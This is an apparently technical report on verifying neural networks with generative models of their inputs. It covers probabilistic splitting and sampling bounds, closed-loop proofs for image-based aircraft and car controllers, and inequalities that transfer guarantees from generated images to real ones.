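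The problem itself must also meet two conditions. First, the violation probability must not exactly equal the limit the user asks about. If the user asks whether it is at most 1% and it is exactly 1%, the bounds may approach 1% forever without settling the question. Second, the network's output must have probability zero of lying exactly on the threshold between safe and unsafe. The worked example meets this condition with a threshold of 3 but would not with a threshold of 0, because the output is 0 for every positive z and half of the prior's probability would lie on the boundary. Boetius and colleagues consider both conditions mild, since moving the threshold by a tiny amount is enough to restore them.

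### Input distributions for tables of personal data

A network that reads a table row, such as a person's age, education and working hours, doesn't need an image generator in front of it. One can fit a distribution to the rows directly. A Bayesian network does this with one conditional distribution per variable:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i),$$

where the parents of a variable are the few others on which it directly depends. Working hours might depend on age and sex, for example. These conditional distributions give the probability of any box, such as all women between 30 and 40 who work at least 35 hours a week, so PV can use a Bayesian network as it stands.

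Boetius and colleagues fitted one to US census data with eight variables and trained small networks to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The property to verify was demographic parity between the sexes, the fairness condition from the first section. Four variables allow 38,000 possible people, and eight allow 2.4 billion. Checking every possible person was faster than PV for up to three variables. PV solved the tasks with up to seven variables in less than 30 minutes each, but reached the one-hour time limit on the task with eight.

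On the four-variable task, PV's runtime was almost the same for a network of 10 neurons as for one of 10,000. Boetius and colleagues caution that the larger networks were no better at this task, so they may not have learned a more complicated boundary between the two answers.

A fitted Bayesian network can have the same kinds of faults as an image generator. If the network does not link age and education, directly or through other variables, it gives some probability to teenagers with doctorates, and a verifier will count violations on those inputs too. A Bayesian network also does not help with images, because the boxes would again be boxes of pixel values.

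### Following a line through the network

GenProve, which verifies segments between the latent vectors of two images, computes probabilities without splitting a latent box. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev introduced it as ApproxLine in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020). The published version followed in 2021, but the figures below are from the 2020 version.

The input is a latent vector drawn uniformly from a segment. As in GCert, the ReLU layers turn the segment into an exact chain of straight pieces. GenProve stores each piece with its probability, which is the fraction of the original segment's length that maps to that piece. At the output, it adds up the probabilities of the violating parts.

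The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and decoders produce more pieces than classifiers do. GenProve therefore replaces runs of short neighbouring pieces with a single box that encloses them, and assigns the box their total probability. It then propagates the box through the remaining layers using interval arithmetic. At the output, the box's probability counts towards both the lower and upper bounds on the violation probability if the box lies entirely in the violating region, and only towards the upper bound if it lies partly inside.

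The generator from the worked example shows how merging can loosen the bounds. On the segment from z = −3 to z = 1, violations occur where z < −1.5, which is 37.5% of the length. G turns this segment into two pieces, one from (−3, 3) to (0, 0) with probability 75%, and one from (0, 0) to (1, 1) with probability 25%. Replacing the short piece with a box leaves both bounds at 37.5%, because x₂ − x₁ is at most 1 everywhere in that box. Replacing both pieces with one large box would give bounds of 0% and 100%. GenProve's merging rule therefore favours short pieces.

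Mirman and colleagues tested their method on 64 × 64 photographs of celebrities. The decoder had 74,128 neurons, and a second network with 24,676 neurons detected 40 attributes such as "bald" or "young". For 100 pairs of photographs with matching attributes, they computed upper and lower bounds on the fraction of the segment between the two latent vectors whose decoded images kept those attributes. The bounds were less than 0.002 apart on average and took less than 30 seconds per pair to compute. The exact method without merging often ran out of memory. Methods that enclose the whole set of images in one convex shape proved nothing, because any such shape also contains the meaningless average of the two end images.

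Some individual results were even tighter. On a segment from one face to its mirror image, which makes the head appear to turn, the bounds differed by less than 0.000003. When the team added a moustache to a face, the detector was correct about "no beard" on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the segment. For 30 of the 40 attributes, they proved that the answer stayed correct along the entire segment.

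These probabilities are so precise because each is computed along a chosen line segment, which has only one dimension, even though the latent space has 32 or 64. They apply to a uniform distribution along that segment, not to the latent prior. To estimate the violation probability under the whole prior, one could compute the share of violations, weighted by the prior, along many random lines through the latent space and average the results, but the estimate would have sampling error.

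### Sampling

The simplest way to estimate the violation probability is to draw n latent vectors from the prior, run the composed network on each and count the violations. Let p be the true violation probability and p̂ the share of violations in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat p - p| \geq t\,\big] \leq 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

For an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05 when t = 0.01. This requires n = ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400 samples, regardless of the number of latent dimensions or the size of the network. Sampling also isn't subject to the verifier's restrictions on architecture. It works with a diffusion model of fifty steps, and it can include the output noise of a VAE decoder with almost no extra computation.

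If no violation occurs in n samples, a simpler calculation gives a better bound. A network with violation probability p produces no violations in n samples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% for n = 3,000 and p = 0.1%. Observing no violations in 3,000 samples therefore gives 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most about 0.1%.

Lowering the bound on the violation probability takes many more samples than raising the confidence. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% takes 4.6 times as many samples without a violation, while lowering the bound from one in a thousand to one in a million takes a thousand times as many.

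These figures hold only if the number of samples is fixed in advance. Someone who keeps sampling until the result looks good enough has a higher chance of error than the formula gives. To avoid this when comparing their method with sampling, Mirman and colleagues drew samples until the interval was narrow enough, discarded them, and then drew a fresh set of the estimated size. Testing several networks causes a similar problem. If an engineer trains 20 networks that each have a violation probability of 0.1%, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will show no violations in 3,000 samples.

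In that comparison, sampling often failed to finish within the 60-second limit. But the target was an interval only 0.002 wide with 99.99% confidence, which takes almost four million samples if the probability is near one half. An interval ten times as wide would take about 38,000 samples.

### What certain bounds add

For most purposes, the certainty of a proof adds little over 99.9999% confidence. Proofs are more useful for establishing very small violation probabilities. If a verifier proves that every latent vector in the box [−6, 6]² is safe, the violation probability under a standard two-dimensional Gaussian prior is at most four in a billion. Sampling would need about 760 million runs without a violation to support the same bound with 95% confidence.

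A list of decided boxes also shows where the violations are. An engineer can generate images from the violating boxes and look for what they have in common. Random samples also give examples of violations, but they can't show that a region of the latent space contains none.

The boxes remain valid if the latent distribution changes, because whether a whole box is safe doesn't depend on how often its latent vectors occur. If z in the worked example has a mean of −1 instead of 0, the same four intervals bound the violation probability between 15.9% and 50%, and after the cut at −1.5 it is 30.9%. The verifier doesn't have to run again. This is useful if the generator produces the right images but with the wrong frequencies.

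### The cost of latent dimension

Splitting becomes slow in high dimensions because each box holds so little probability. Suppose the output bounds can decide a box only if none of its sides is longer than 1. Under PV's splitting rule, the most probable boxes of this size have sides from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0, and each holds 0.341^d of a d-dimensional Gaussian. This gives a minimum number of boxes for deciding 99% of the prior:

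| Latent dimensions | Probability of the largest box | Boxes needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.7% | 9 |
| 5 | 0.46% | 214 |
| 10 | 0.002% | 46,000 |
| 20 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 billion |
| 64 | 10⁻³⁰ | 7 × 10²⁹ |

About 18,400 samples are enough for an error of one percentage point in every row. The assumption about side lengths is too pessimistic if some latent dimensions have little effect on the output, because the boxes can then stay long in those directions. If the worked example had 63 more latent dimensions that did not affect G's output, the same few cuts would still be enough.

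The boundary between safe and violating latent vectors adds to the computation because boxes that straddle it remain undecided, however small they are. In d dimensions the boundary is usually a surface with d − 1 dimensions, so covering it takes roughly (1/h)^(d−1) boxes of side h, which together hold a probability proportional to h. Making the gap ten times narrower therefore takes about 10^(d−1) times as many boxes, or 10,000 times as many in five dimensions. This rough estimate fits the ACAS Xu results fairly well. With five inputs, 360 times as much time should make the gap 360^(1/4) = 4.4 times narrower, and the measured factors were 4.4, 5.4 and 15.8.

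The method of Li and colleagues places the cuts more carefully. They use Gaussian inputs, as in a latent prior, and look for "probabilistic hulls", which are boxes aligned with the axes of the Gaussian that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Their algorithm draws random points in an undecided box, runs the network on them, and keeps mostly those whose outputs are close to the safety threshold. From these points it builds a regression tree, a statistical model that divides a space with a series of cuts. The cuts tend to follow the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs and leave large boxes on either side. A verifier then checks each box, so the bounds are correct even when unlucky samples slow the method down.

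On nine ACAS Xu networks, the method took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes and left gaps of 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points. ProbStar, a tool that follows sets through the network symbolically, took longer on every network and left wider gaps. The team also reports that branch and bound timed out after two hours on all nine, but this baseline always splits the longest side, while PV uses a better rule, so the result doesn't show that their method is faster than PV. PV also has valid bounds at any time, so it can still return a result if it times out.

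The other main test was a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs. Li and colleagues describe this as high-dimensional and did not try branch and bound on it. Their own method finished within 34 seconds when run in parallel, but left gaps of between 8 and 65 percentage points. A longer run would narrow them, since the algorithm stopped once every undecided box held less than 0.1% of the probability. Nine dimensions would be few for an image generator's latent space, and the controller has only 100 hidden neurons. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method still suffers from the curse of dimensionality in the worst case.

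### Splitting on neurons

In BaB-prob, Wang and Tsiotras extended the other kind of split used by α,β-CROWN to computing probabilities. This split is on whether a hidden ReLU neuron is active, which makes the neuron linear in each case. The table shows the share of tasks each tool solved within two minutes, using the better of two versions of BaB-prob.

| Benchmark | Inputs | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
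| LinearizeNN | 4 | 100% | 95% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| SafeNLP | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| Collins RUL | 400–800 | 94% | 97% |
| ReluSplitter, digits | 784 | 19% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

PV is better with four or five inputs, and BaB-prob is better with more. Most Collins RUL tasks were easy, since a third tool that never splits anything solved 92% of them, which may explain why Collins RUL looks like an exception. SafeNLP is the most relevant row for generators because it has about as many inputs as a small VAE has latent dimensions. However, all the tasks involve only a little noise around one input, and many more neurons would switch between active and inactive over a whole latent prior.

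Splitting on neurons also makes the probabilities harder to compute, because the resulting regions have slanted sides and their probabilities are no longer products of one-dimensional probabilities. Wang and Tsiotras estimated them by random sampling, with confidence above 99.99% on nearly all tasks. The results are therefore statistical, and sampling the network directly can provide the same kind of guarantee. Each task was to determine whether the network is safe with probability at least 95%. If the true probability is 97%, about 11,500 direct samples typically suffice to confirm this with 99.99% confidence. BaB-prob would have a clearer advantage if it computed guaranteed bounds for the slanted regions, but computing such bounds is slow in high dimensions.

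### Sampling only the undecided part

A user who accepts a statistical guarantee can combine splitting with sampling. The decided boxes contribute a known amount to the violation probability, so only the undecided ones need sampling. This is easy under a Gaussian prior, because one can pick a box according to its probability and then draw each coordinate independently within the box's limits.

If the undecided boxes hold a share g of the prior, an error of t in the estimate for those boxes changes the total by gt. After the first three cuts in the worked example, 13.6% of the prior is undecided. An overall error of one percentage point then allows an error of 7.4 points within the undecided interval, and 341 samples are enough for 95% confidence, compared with 18,400 without splitting. In a latent space with many dimensions, splitting may reduce the number of samples only slightly, because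 it leaves most of the prior undecided.

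## Controllers that act on generated camera images

A network that steers a vehicle receives several images a second, and what the camera sees next depends on how the network has just steered. Proving such a controller safe requires a generator whose images follow from the vehicle's position. A state-conditioned generator takes the physical state s, such as an aircraft's offset and heading on a runway, and a latent vector z for everything else that affects the picture, such as lighting. The network under test f turns the image into an action, and the laws of motion h give the next state:

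$$s_{t+1} = h\big(s_t,\; f(G(s_t, z_t))\big).$$

The composed network f(G(s, z)) has only a few inputs, and engineers can write the safety property in physical terms, such as "the aircraft stays within 10 metres of the centre line".

### Maps of proved and refuted cells

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify: Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, used such a generator to check a network on single images, before any steering. The network estimates a car's distance to a lane marker. A decoder trained on 10,000 simulator images turns a distance and a yaw angle into a 16 × 16 image. The property requires the network's estimate to be within 0.25 metres of the distance given to the decoder.

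They divided the distances and angles into 400 cells and ran a verifier on each. It proved 218 cells correct, found a counterexample in 56 and left 126 undecided. This took 208 hours, although both networks were tiny. Each counterexample is a distance and an angle, so an engineer learns which situation causes the failure without interpreting an image. The failures clustered where the car was close to the line and turned one way, or about three metres from it and turned the other way.

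This decoder has no latent vector, so it produces one image per state. In a second experiment, some training images had a gap in the line, and a conditional VAE learned to represent the gap with one latent number. With that number between −0.1 and 0.1, the verifier proved the property for 89 of 242 cells, refuted it for 88 and left 65 undecided. Under a standard Gaussian prior, this range holds only 8% of the probability. The property also allowed the distance estimate to be wrong by 0.5, while the distances spanned 0.25. If both figures use the same unit, a network that always returned the middle distance would have passed in every cell.

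### Keeping an aircraft on the runway

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) adds a model of an aircraft's motion to the verification. The aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second with a camera on its wing. A neural network takes an 8 × 16 greyscale image and estimates the aircraft's offset from the centre line and its heading error. A fixed formula converts these estimates into a steering angle.

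Katz and colleagues first trained a convolutional GAN on 10,000 flight-simulator images of a 200-metre stretch of one runway. They then trained a smaller ReLU network to imitate it, because their verifier could handle only this simpler kind of network. The generator's two latent inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 and mainly represent the position along the runway, which determines whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

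The proof has four steps:

1. Divide the offsets and headings into 128 × 128 cells.
2. For each cell, compute the smallest and largest steering angle over all its states and all permitted latent vectors.
3. Use the laws of motion to enclose the possible next states in a rectangle, and count every cell that the rectangle touches as a possible successor.
4. Mark the cells off the runway as potentially unsafe, then mark every cell with a potentially unsafe successor, until no new cells appear.

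With F(c) = 1 for a potentially unsafe cell and 0 for a safe one, the last step computes

$$F(c) = \max_{c' \,\in\, \text{successors of } c} F(c')$$

for every cell on the runway. The controller provably keeps the aircraft on the runway from any offset, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. The remaining cells are undecided, and most of those on the runway have the aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards. A forward analysis also showed that an aircraft starting within 10 metres and 10° of the centre line reaches a small region around it within 16 seconds and stays there.

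To check the generator, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest image it could produce to each training image, given the same state. For the generator they chose, even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge. The check also showed that another generator seemed to produce only views between the dashes of the centre line. But the check used training images, so it doesn't measure how well the generator covers new ones, and a small pixel distance doesn't guarantee a similar steering angle. The controller's estimates were about equally noisy on simulator and generated images, and taxi runs from nine starting positions looked similar with both. These tests are evidence that the generator works for ordinary images, but not that it works in the worst case.

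### Rounding errors and unrolling

Rounding the reachable states up to whole cells can make a proof fail. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) encountered this in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* with a car braking for a stationary obstacle, modelled in steps of a twentieth of a second. Each cell covers 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed. In the farthest and slowest cell, the car is at least 59.4 metres away and moves at most 1.5 centimetres per step. That is enough to cross into the next cell, and the analysis then allows the car to be anywhere in it, including 60 centimetres closer. Rounding also adds back the speed that braking removed. After 99 steps, or about five seconds, the analysis can't rule out a collision, even though the car would need more than three minutes to reach the obstacle.

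Cai and colleagues made two changes, composition and unrolling. Composition adds the laws of motion to the network as a final stage, so the verifier bounds the next state directly. The earlier method bounded the steering angle and then combined its extremes with the extremes of the cell, even when these couldn't occur together. Unrolling chains several copies of the generator, controller and laws of motion into one network and rounds only at the end. Each copy has its own latent vector, so the number of inputs grows with the number of steps.

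| Method | Taxiing: cells in the final reachable set | Braking: cells proved safe, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 661 | none |
| Composition, 1 step | 383 | 0 |
| Composition, 2 steps | 240 | 384 |
| Composition, 3 steps | not attempted | 2,669 |

Simulations found collisions from 3,463 of the braking cells, leaving 3,868 undecided. Slowing the controller to five decisions per second reduced the undecided share to 3.5%, because the car moves further between roundings. It also made the controller slightly more dangerous, raising the number of cells with a known collision by 4.4%.

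The braking proof in effect covers little more than one image for each distance. The generator's four latent numbers follow a standard Gaussian, but the proof restricts each to ±0.01, and together these limits include only about four billionths of the prior probability.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) have since decided every cell of this benchmark, presumably with the same narrow latent range. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found a collision in the other 3,464. For most of the proofs, they computed forwards to find the states reachable at an intermediate time, computed backwards from the collision to find the states at that time that could still lead to it, and showed that the two sets don't overlap. The work took 1,043 GPU-hours, nearly all on cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided.

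### Latent numbers with a physical meaning

A box of GAN latent vectors doesn't correspond to any particular range of weather or lighting. Akinwande and colleagues therefore trained a different generator, a stochastic world model, on simulator images and the conditions used to render them. Each of this model's latent variables is a physical quantity with a known range, so a proof over a latent box covers a range of conditions an engineer can name.

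On new colour images of the braking scene, the world model scored 0.823 in structural similarity, compared with 0.489 for a GAN with about 130 times as many parameters. Part of this advantage probably comes from the world model's training, which, unlike the GAN's, directly rewarded structural similarity. Using the world model as the camera, Akinwande and colleagues proved 4,677 cells safe and found collisions in 3,498. They had not yet analysed most of the rest.

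To get these results, they replaced the benchmark's attention-based network for estimating distance with a convolutional one. In a separate comparison with about 10 GPU-hours for each network, they proved 120 cells with the convolutional network and only 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the convolutional network was much less accurate, with an average error of 0.38 metres compared with 0.17 metres for the attention network.

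### Any latent vector, or a random one

All of these closed-loop proofs let z take any value in its box at every step. They therefore give a worst-case guarantee that no sequence of images generated from the box leads to a failure, without assuming anything about how often each image occurs or how it depends on the previous one.

However, the box allows image sequences that no camera would record. In the training runs of Akinwande and colleagues, the conditions stayed fixed throughout each run, but in the proof the lighting can switch between its extremes 20 times a second. A proof of safety still covers steady lighting, but a collision found by the analysis may occur only when the lighting flickers. Keeping z fixed for the whole journey would rule out such sequences. An unrolled network can do this by feeding the same z to every copy, but rounding to cells discards z. Preserving z would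 require adding it to the state, and each additional latent number would multiply the number of cells.

Drawing z at random gives a probability instead. Let u_k(s) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps of s, with u_k(s) = 1 if s itself is unsafe. For all other states,

$$u_{k+1}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[u_k\big(h(s, f(G(s,z)))\big)\Big].$$

Replacing the average with a maximum gives the worst-case calculation that Katz and colleagues used. Averaging treats z as independent at each step, as if lighting or dirt on the lens changed at random from one image to the next.

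A worst-case proof over part of the latent space gives little assurance about a long journey with randomly drawn latent vectors. Katz and colleagues noticed visual artefacts near the edges of their latent space and restricted both latent numbers to ±0.8, which keeps 64% of the prior. Cai and colleagues report that the taxiing controller runs once a second, so 16 seconds require 16 images. If z were drawn independently each time, the probability that all 16 latent vectors lie in the verified box would be 0.64¹⁶, or less than 0.1%. The proof is therefore useful only if the smaller box itself describes the possible images well.

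### From one image to a whole journey

Even an exact violation probability for single images doesn't determine the probability that a journey contains a failure. If each image causes a failure with probability 0.1%, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one in 1,000 images is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

The same 0.1% per image is compatible with very different results:

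| How failures are related | Journeys with at least one failure |
|---|---|
| One failure in every journey | 100% |
| Independent from image to image | 63% |
| Shared by each block of 50 images, with independent blocks | 2% |
| Shared by the whole journey | 0.1% |

Real images are strongly correlated in time because a wet patch or low sun stays in view for many images. Failures therefore tend to cluster in fewer journeys, but they can be more dangerous. A controller can often recover from one wrong command when the next image arrives, but at 20 images per second, 50 wrong commands in a row last 2.5 seconds, so the share of journeys with a failure does not equal the accident rate.

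The controller also affects which images it receives. Katz and colleagues sampled positions evenly across the runway, but an aircraft under good control spends most of its time near the centre. A controller that drifts towards the edge might receive difficult images far more often than they appear in an even sample. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* raises a related problem with an earlier simplified model of a vision system, whose probabilistic guarantee of soundness did not translate into a probability that the overall system is safe.

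### Allowing for the generator's errors

A learned generator is not necessary for simple scenes. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) splits the scene into objects, applies geometric transformations to each and computes bounds on every pixel of the recombined image. The tests use simple control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. A street or a runway in bad weather would be much harder to describe this way.

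Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, use a learned generator and measure how much its images change the system's trajectories. They draw starting states at random, run the system from each one with real camera images and again with generated ones, and score each pair of runs by how far the two trajectories separate. They sort the N scores from smallest to largest, take the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, and widen the reachable set of the system that runs on generated images by that amount.

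This technique, conformal prediction, requires a new journey to be exchangeable with the measured ones, as it is when all starting states are independent draws from the same distribution. The new journey's score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it stays within the bound with probability at least 1 − α. If R̂_t is the widened set at step t, then

$$\Pr\big[s_t \in \hat{R}_t \text{ for every step } t\big] \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

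For example, with 99 pairs and α = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest score. Suppose the score is the largest gap at any step, and the 95th smallest is 0.3 metres. If a verifier proves that the generated system stays within 8 metres of the centre line, the real system stays within 8.3 metres for the whole journey with probability at least 95%.

Correlation between successive images doesn't affect this bound, because each journey counts as a single observation. Bounding each step separately requires many more journeys, because the allowed failure probability α must be divided among the T steps, as Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. For 95% confidence over 1,000 steps, each step needs 99.995% confidence, and a finite bound at that level takes at least 19,999 measured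 journeys, compared with 19 for a single score covering the whole journey.

One method treats the perception network's output as the true position plus an error, and bounds that error with conformal prediction. It uses no image generator. Errors are larger in some states than in others, so the method computes a separate bound for each region of the state space. On a simulated car climbing a hill and a small racing car with a laser scanner, these regional bounds gave smaller reachable sets than bounds that vary only with time.

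In the method of Geng, Zhou and colleagues, the generator has no latent vector and produces one image per state. Its training also penalises any difference between the controller's actions on real and generated images. In a revised version of the paper, this penalty reduced the average gap between trajectories in the hill-climbing task from 3.05% to 0.07% of the range of states. With a very large penalty, the images became much less accurate but the trajectories stayed close. As Geng, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the generator then fits the controller rather than the camera. A bound measured with one controller therefore doesn't carry over to another, or to the same controller after retraining.

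Leaving out the latent vector also made the proofs tighter. With the same verifier, a conditional GAN with a two-dimensional latent vector gave reachable sets 2 to 637 times as large. But a generator with one image per state loses little in the three original tasks, because their "real" images come from a simulator that draws simple scenes. A real camera can record many different images from the same position.

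The 95% is an average over starting states, so the 5% of journeys that exceed the bound could all begin in the same corner of the runway. The bound is also no longer valid if the weather or the camera changes after the measurements. The statistical part doesn't need a generator. Conformal prediction on 99 real journeys, each scored by its largest distance from the centre line, shows that the next journey will stay within the largest of these distances with probability at least 99%. The generator is more useful for mapping the starting states from which the simulated system provably succeeds, since a sample of journeys leaves gaps between its starting points.

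## When a guarantee on generated inputs holds for real ones

A violation probability computed over a latent space describes generated images, while engineers need to know how often the network fails on real ones. The usual argument from one to the other has three premises:

1. The verifier is sound.
2. The violation probability under the generated distribution is p.
3. The generated distribution is close to the data distribution.

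The conclusion is that the real violation probability is close to p.

Engineers can check the first two premises fairly well. Rounding errors and simplified activation functions can undermine a proof, and sampling adds error to p, but these effects are usually small or have a known size. The verifier cannot check the third premise, which has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to measure closeness.

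Fijalkow and Gupta split the third premise into two assumptions, that the generator produces a wide variety of images and that nearly all of them are realistic. They tested realism with human readers, but for variety they only cite the general success of GANs. They also trained two GANs on disjoint sets of about 17,000 images per digit and found that classifiers scored about the same with both. The sample of training images therefore seems to matter little, but two GANs with the same design and training procedure could still omit the same kinds of digit.

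In conventional software verification, engineers write a model of the environment by hand. Toledo and colleagues note that a proof requires a model that includes every input that can occur, while a search for counterexamples requires one that includes only inputs that can occur. A trained generator meets neither requirement exactly, and Toledo and colleagues leave for further studies the question of how to guarantee its faithfulness.

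Four measures of closeness between the generated and real distributions each give a transfer bound, an inequality that uses the violation probability for generated inputs to bound the one for real inputs. The verification papers discussed so far don't state these bounds. The derivations and numerical examples are original to this report and use only textbook inequalities.

### Total variation distance

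Let P_D be the data distribution, P_G the generated distribution and V the set of inputs on which the network breaks the property. The total variation distance ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that P_D and P_G assign to the same set:

$$\varepsilon = \sup_A |P_D(A) - P_G(A)|.$$

Since V is one of these sets,

$$P_D(V) \leq p + \varepsilon.$$

If p is 2% and ε is 0.01, the real violation probability is between 1% and 3%.

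For small p, the bound depends almost entirely on ε. With p = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.01, the real violation probability is at most 1.0001%, and proving that generated images never cause a violation would lower this bound only to 1%. The bound is attainable. Suppose 1% of real images show night scenes, and the generator reproduces the daytime images perfectly but never produces a night scene. If the network fails on every night scene and on one in a million daytime images, its real violation probability is about 1%, or 10,000 times p.

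An ε of 0.01 is a very demanding standard. If a discriminator is given real and generated images equally often, its best possible accuracy is (1 + ε)/2, or 50.5% for ε = 0.01. If a discriminator is right 60% of the time, then ε must be at least 0.2. Accuracy of only 50% doesn't show that ε is small, because another discriminator might do better. Experiments can easily show that two distributions differ, but an upper bound on ε has to cover every possible set of images.

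Comparing the tested network's accuracy on real and generated inputs can also reveal a difference between the two distributions. One of Fijalkow and Gupta's small classifiers was right on 99.90% of test digits and 97.84% of generated ones, so the distributions of labelled images differ by roughly 0.02 or more, ignoring sampling error.

### Wrong frequencies and missing inputs

The total variation distance between generated and real images can be large even if the generator produces every kind of image, because it may produce them at the wrong frequencies. Suppose snow appears in 10% of real images but only 2% of generated ones, and the generator is otherwise perfect. Then ε is 0.08, so the bound is at least 8% however small p is. But the real violation probability is at most 5p, because snowy images are five times as frequent in reality as among generated images, and all other images are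 slightly less frequent.

For the general case, set aside a group of real inputs that the generator misses or produces far too rarely, and let m be their share of the data distribution. Suppose that outside this group, real inputs are at most w times as frequent as generated ones. The missing group contributes at most m to the real violation probability, and the other inputs contribute at most wp, so

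$$P_D(V) \leq wp + m.$$

With w = 5, p = 10⁻⁶ and m = 0, the bound is 0.0005%. Raising m to 0.1% raises the bound to 0.1005%, nearly all of which comes from the missing inputs.

Invalid outputs loosen this bound far less than missing inputs do. If 4% of generated images are nonsense and the rest follow the data distribution exactly, then w = 1/0.96 and the bound is about 1.04p. If the generator instead misses 4% of real images, the bound is at least 4%. Fijalkow and Gupta's untested assumption about variety therefore matters more for a guarantee than their other assumption.

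Both w and m are difficult to measure. Weather records can show how often it snows, but not whether the generator produces the right proportion of heavy snow at dusk. There is also more than one way to divide inputs into missing and present. Counting only the inputs that the generator never produces as missing keeps m small but may make w enormous. Including those it rarely produces lowers w but raises m.

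### When generated images fill only a thin surface

For many generators, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. If a decoder has fewer latent variables than pixels, its images form a thin surface A, on which real photographs practically never lie. Then P_G(A) = 1 and P_D(A) = 0, so the distance is 1. The total variation bound becomes p + 1. In the other bound, m is 1 because the whole data distribution belongs to the missing group, so neither bound gives any information.

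The total variation distance between real and generated inputs can be 1 even when every real input is close to a generated one. In the worked example with a violation probability of 6.7%, the generator turns a Gaussian number z into the point (z, |z|), and a violation occurs when x₂ − x₁ exceeds 3. Suppose the real sensor records x₂ with a constant offset of 0.1, so real inputs have the form (z, |z| + 0.1). The real points form the same V-shaped line shifted upwards, and the two lines never meet, so the total variation distance is 1. The real violation probability is still 7.4%, close to the generated one.

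A proof over the original line would not cover any real input. Likewise, a proof over a decoder's outputs does not cover real photographs that lie slightly off the surface those outputs form. The network might be right on every generated image and wrong on every photograph, because its output can change between a generated image and a nearby photograph. This is unlikely for a network trained on photographs, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

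Digital images have a finite number of brightness levels, so a generated image can in principle match a photograph exactly once its pixels are rounded, but this rarely happens in practice. If each of 784 rounded pixels matched with probability 90%, independently of the others, the whole image would match with probability about 10⁻³⁶. A normalizing flow's outputs aren't confined to a thin surface, but this alone doesn't make the total variation distance between generated and real images small.

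### Wasserstein distance and a safety margin

The Wasserstein distance W can handle the shifted line because it accounts for the distance between images. It is the smallest average distance between paired real and generated images, over all pairings that preserve both distributions. For the shifted line, W is 0.1.

The network must also change gradually between partners. Let s(x) be a safety margin that is negative exactly when the network violates the property. If the steering angle must stay within 5° of straight ahead, for example, s(x) can be 5° minus the size of the angle. Suppose s is L-Lipschitz, so that it changes by at most L times the distance between two images. Then for any γ > 0,

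$$P_D(V) \leq \Pr_{x \sim P_G}[s(x) < \gamma] + \frac{LW}{\gamma}.$$

When a real image causes a violation, either its generated partner has a margin below γ, or the two images' margins differ by more than γ. In the second case, the images are more than γ/L apart. The distance between partners averages W, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds γ/L with probability at most LW/γ.

In a 784-pixel image, an error of 1% of the brightness range in every pixel gives a distance of 0.01 × √784 = 0.28. Suppose W is 0.28, the steering angle changes by at most 2° per unit of distance, and 1% of generated images have a margin below γ = 4°. The probability of a violation on a real image is then at most 1% + 2 × 0.28/4 = 15%. To reduce the distance term from 14% to 0.1%, W would have to fall to 0.002, or less than one ten-thousandth of the brightness range per pixel.

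Markov's inequality is loose because it allows for a few pairs very far apart. If some pairing has a root-mean-square distance of 0.28, Chebyshev's inequality replaces the 14% with 0.14², or about 2%. L must also hold between real and generated images, so proving that the network's output changes gradually along the generated surface is not enough. A value of L for the whole pixel space would work, but it is often much larger than the rate at which the output changes between similar photographs.

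Adding random noise to every input, during both verification and use, spreads the generated and real distributions over the whole image space and can make the total variation distance between them less than 1. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each pixel, that distance is at most W/(σ√(2π)). For W = 0.28, reducing this bound to 0.01 requires σ = 11, which is 11 times the full brightness range and would destroy the image.

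### Proofs that extend beyond the generated images

A proof can also cover the space around the generated surface. Suppose a verifier proves the property for every image within distance r of G(z), for all z in a latent region R. A real image can then cause a violation only if it is farther than r from all of these generated images:

$$P_D(V) \leq \Pr_{x \sim P_D}\Big[\min_{z \in R}\|x - G(z)\| > r\Big].$$

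Neither p nor the latent prior appears in this bound, so it doesn't depend on how often the generator produces each image. Engineers can estimate the right-hand side by taking new photographs and searching, for each one, for a latent vector in R whose generated image is within r of it. If the search fails for 10 of 3,000 independent photographs, the real violation probability is at most about 0.57% with 95% confidence. Overlooking a suitable latent vector only raises this estimate, so the bound still holds. Katz and colleagues measured these distances for their runway generator, but they used its training images and had no proof covering the space between generated and real images.

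Verification becomes harder because the verifier has to add an unknown change to every pixel of G(z). This brings back hundreds of inputs, although each varies only a little. For classifiers, r also has a limit. If a generated 4 and a generated 9 are less than 2r apart, the image halfway between them would have to be classified as both a 4 and a 9, so no classifier can satisfy the property. With a blurry generator, r must be large to reach sharp photographs, so it is more likely to exceed this limit.

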